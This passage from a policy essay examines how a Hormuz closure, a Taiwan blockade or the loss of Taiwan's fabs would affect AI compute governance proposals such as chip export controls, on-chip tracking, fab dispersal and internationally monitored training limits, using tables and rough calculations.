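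A distant disruption doesn't prevent any of this. President Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping in November 2026, while Hormuz was still mostly closed. The new chip rule that the US government issued that day did more to complicate a bargain over AI than the disruption in the strait did.

A blockade of Taiwan would be much worse. Barnett thinks a direct war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy impossible. It could also push both countries to build stronger AI faster, because each might expect a military advantage. A blockade without shooting would leave the embassies open, but neither government would be likely to let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres.

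Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive checks, but the treaties' history also shows that inspections can stop when travel is disrupted. American and Russian inspections under the last of them, New START, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that closed airspace and visa rules kept its inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States disputed this. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Whether or not the complaint was sincere, the break in travel gave Russia a reason to keep inspectors out.

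If trade routes were cut, satellites could still detect large data centres, and analysts could study power supplies and old sales records. This remote evidence can show roughly how many chips a site holds, but it can't reliably show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Barnett also describes a last resort in which states switch off their AI chips and let rivals confirm that the machines have no power. That would be simple to check but very expensive, and inspectors would still have to visit.

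If the fabs were gone when the war ended, several countries would be building replacements at the same time, probably with large military orders, and negotiators would need an agreement that covered all of them.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Conditions it needs most | Distant closure, such as Hormuz | Blockade of Taiwan | Taiwan's fabs destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Time, reply | Works | Works, but there are few new chips to refuse | Works, though China's own chips matter more |
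| Offering chips in a bargain | Inputs, passage, Taiwan, reply | Works | Ends within weeks, except for rented computing power | Ends for years, except for rented computing power |
| Refusing machines and service | Upkeep, time, reply | Works | Works, but too slowly to save the fabs | Works, and shapes who rebuilds first |
| Tracking and on-chip limits | Passage and Taiwan, until most chips have them | Works | Covers only the chips that already have them | Covers old equipped chips, and could cover chips from new plants |
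| Monitored limit on training | Passage, time, and trust between rivals | Works | Remote checks only | Unlikely until well after the war |

### Concentrated plants are easier to watch

Barnett calls the concentration of the chip industry a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. If all new AI chips come from a few plants, inspectors can count them as they leave. Barnett would use export controls on chipmaking machines to stop more countries from becoming able to make such chips. Supply planners want nearly the opposite, because a few plants on one island are also easy to blockade.

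Governments have already begun to spread the plants out. These are the main projects, with dates as companies had announced them by early 2026:

| Place | What it makes or will make | Production | What it still brings from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (TSMC) | 4-nanometre chips, then 3 and 2 | 4 nm since late 2024, 3 nm planned for 2027 | Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory |
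| Arizona (Amkor) | Advanced packaging | Planned for early 2028 | Memory and the bases that chips sit on |
| Kumamoto, Japan (TSMC) | 28 to 12 nm, up to 55,000 wafers a month, with 3 nm to follow | Older types since December 2024 | Nearly all its fuel, helium, Dutch machines |
| Hokkaido, Japan (Rapidus) | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 | The same |
| Dresden, Germany (TSMC and partners) | 28 to 12 nm, 40,000 wafers a month | Planned for late 2027 | Japanese chemicals, and packaging that is mostly in Asia |

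Kumamoto's current plant and the Dresden project mainly serve carmakers and other industrial customers, and their chips are not advanced enough for leading AI. Intel has made more advanced chips with EUV machines in Ireland since 2023, but it cancelled a large plant in Germany in 2025. Arizona is well ahead of the other new sites for AI chips. TSMC has said that it will eventually have about 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity there.

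One Arizona fab could supply a lot of AI processors in an emergency. If it finished 20,000 wafers a month, made only AI chips and got 20 good two-part processors from each wafer, it would make 4.8 million processors a year (20,000 × 12 × 20). That is about 70% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents in the American estimate for 2026. Apple and other customers would lose their supply, which is the kind of sacrifice Olson expected of rich countries in wartime.

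Processors made in Arizona would still need Korean memory and packaging in Taiwan. Until packaging plants elsewhere can handle these volumes, a blockade that stopped Taiwan's fabs would also keep Arizona's wafers from being packaged. Packaging is therefore probably the most useful step to move out of Taiwan first. A few more packaging plants would also give inspectors few extra sites to watch.

A rough calculation shows how the two goals conflict. Suppose that in a crisis each government with advanced fabs has a 95% chance of admitting inspectors, and that each place has a 10% chance of being cut off in a given decade, independently of the others.

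| Places with advanced fabs | Chance that every government admits inspectors | Chance that all the places are cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 74% | 0.0001% |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The second and third places provide nearly all the protection against a total loss, while every additional government makes full inspection less likely. It would be better to aim for fabs in two or three well-separated places than in every country that wants one. Separation matters because the risks are not really independent. Japan and South Korea could easily be drawn into a war over Taiwan, and Japan's fabs, like Taiwan's, run on imported fuel.

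### Spreading plants only among states that accept inspection

Barnett's minimum recommendation is a middle course: governments should let chipmaking machines go only to places that would probably comply with a future verification scheme. A country's acceptance of nuclear safeguards is a rough test of this. Japan, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands already let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear sites under strict rules, so they would plausibly accept inspectors in a fab. India, which is building its first commercial fabs for older kinds of chip, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opens only some of its reactors to inspection, so by this test it would be a riskier place for advanced machines.

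The middle course is harder to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would receive most of the new capacity, and a future treaty would require it to let Chinese or international inspectors into plants that also serve its armed forces. China already has advanced fabs and is trying to build its own lithography machines, so a rule about where allies may send machines can't prevent production there if China refuses inspection. The middle course is still useful because it limits how many other governments a future treaty would have to include.

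It also helps governance that new fabs in Arizona, Hokkaido or Dresden still buy their most important machines from ASML. Inspectors who couldn't watch every plant could track the EUV machines instead, since only a few hundred exist and ASML knows where it installed them. Spreading fabs among two or three cooperative places while ASML remains the only maker of EUV machines would keep most of the governance benefit that Barnett wants, but a failure at ASML or its suppliers would still affect everyone.

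### Would losing Taiwan slow AI down?

Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments might do with compute. Cutting Taiwan's trade routes would slow that progress by accident, and people who worry about AI developing too fast might be tempted to welcome it.

Cutting off new chips would probably slow AI less than expected, because progress in training also comes from better algorithms. Barnett collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, a developer's effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes about 14 months. If no new chips arrived and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take about 25 months. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, losing the new chips would lengthen the wait only from about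 five and a half months to nearly seven.

Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so a shortage would slow that work too, and the real delay might be longer. But developers could take chips away from paying customers and use them for training. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which puts the whole stock at roughly 22 million. A training run on 100,000 of them would use less than half a per cent.

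A shortage would therefore restrict the use of existing models, which Barnett's plan spares. It would raise the price of computing power for everyone, and hospitals, schools and small companies would be among the first to cut back, while the richest laboratories and the armed forces could keep training. It also wouldn't stop them from publishing or using better algorithms, and Barnett thinks that restraining progress for more than a few months would require some limits on research.

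Under a verified limit, each government can see that its rival has stopped, which is its main reason for stopping too. During a blockade, each would have to guess whether the other was holding back. Both would probably move chips into military sites, which Barnett considers among the hardest places to inspect, and a record of where the chips were could be out of date within weeks. When the fabs restarted, they would face a backlog of orders with no agreed rule about what the new chips were for.

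Crises sometimes lead to agreements. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections inside each other's territory. If a crisis frightened the United States and China, they might similarly agree on whatever they could check from a distance, such as the size and power use of data centres. A limit on training would need closer checks, and governments would find it easier to negotiate those before a blockade than after one.
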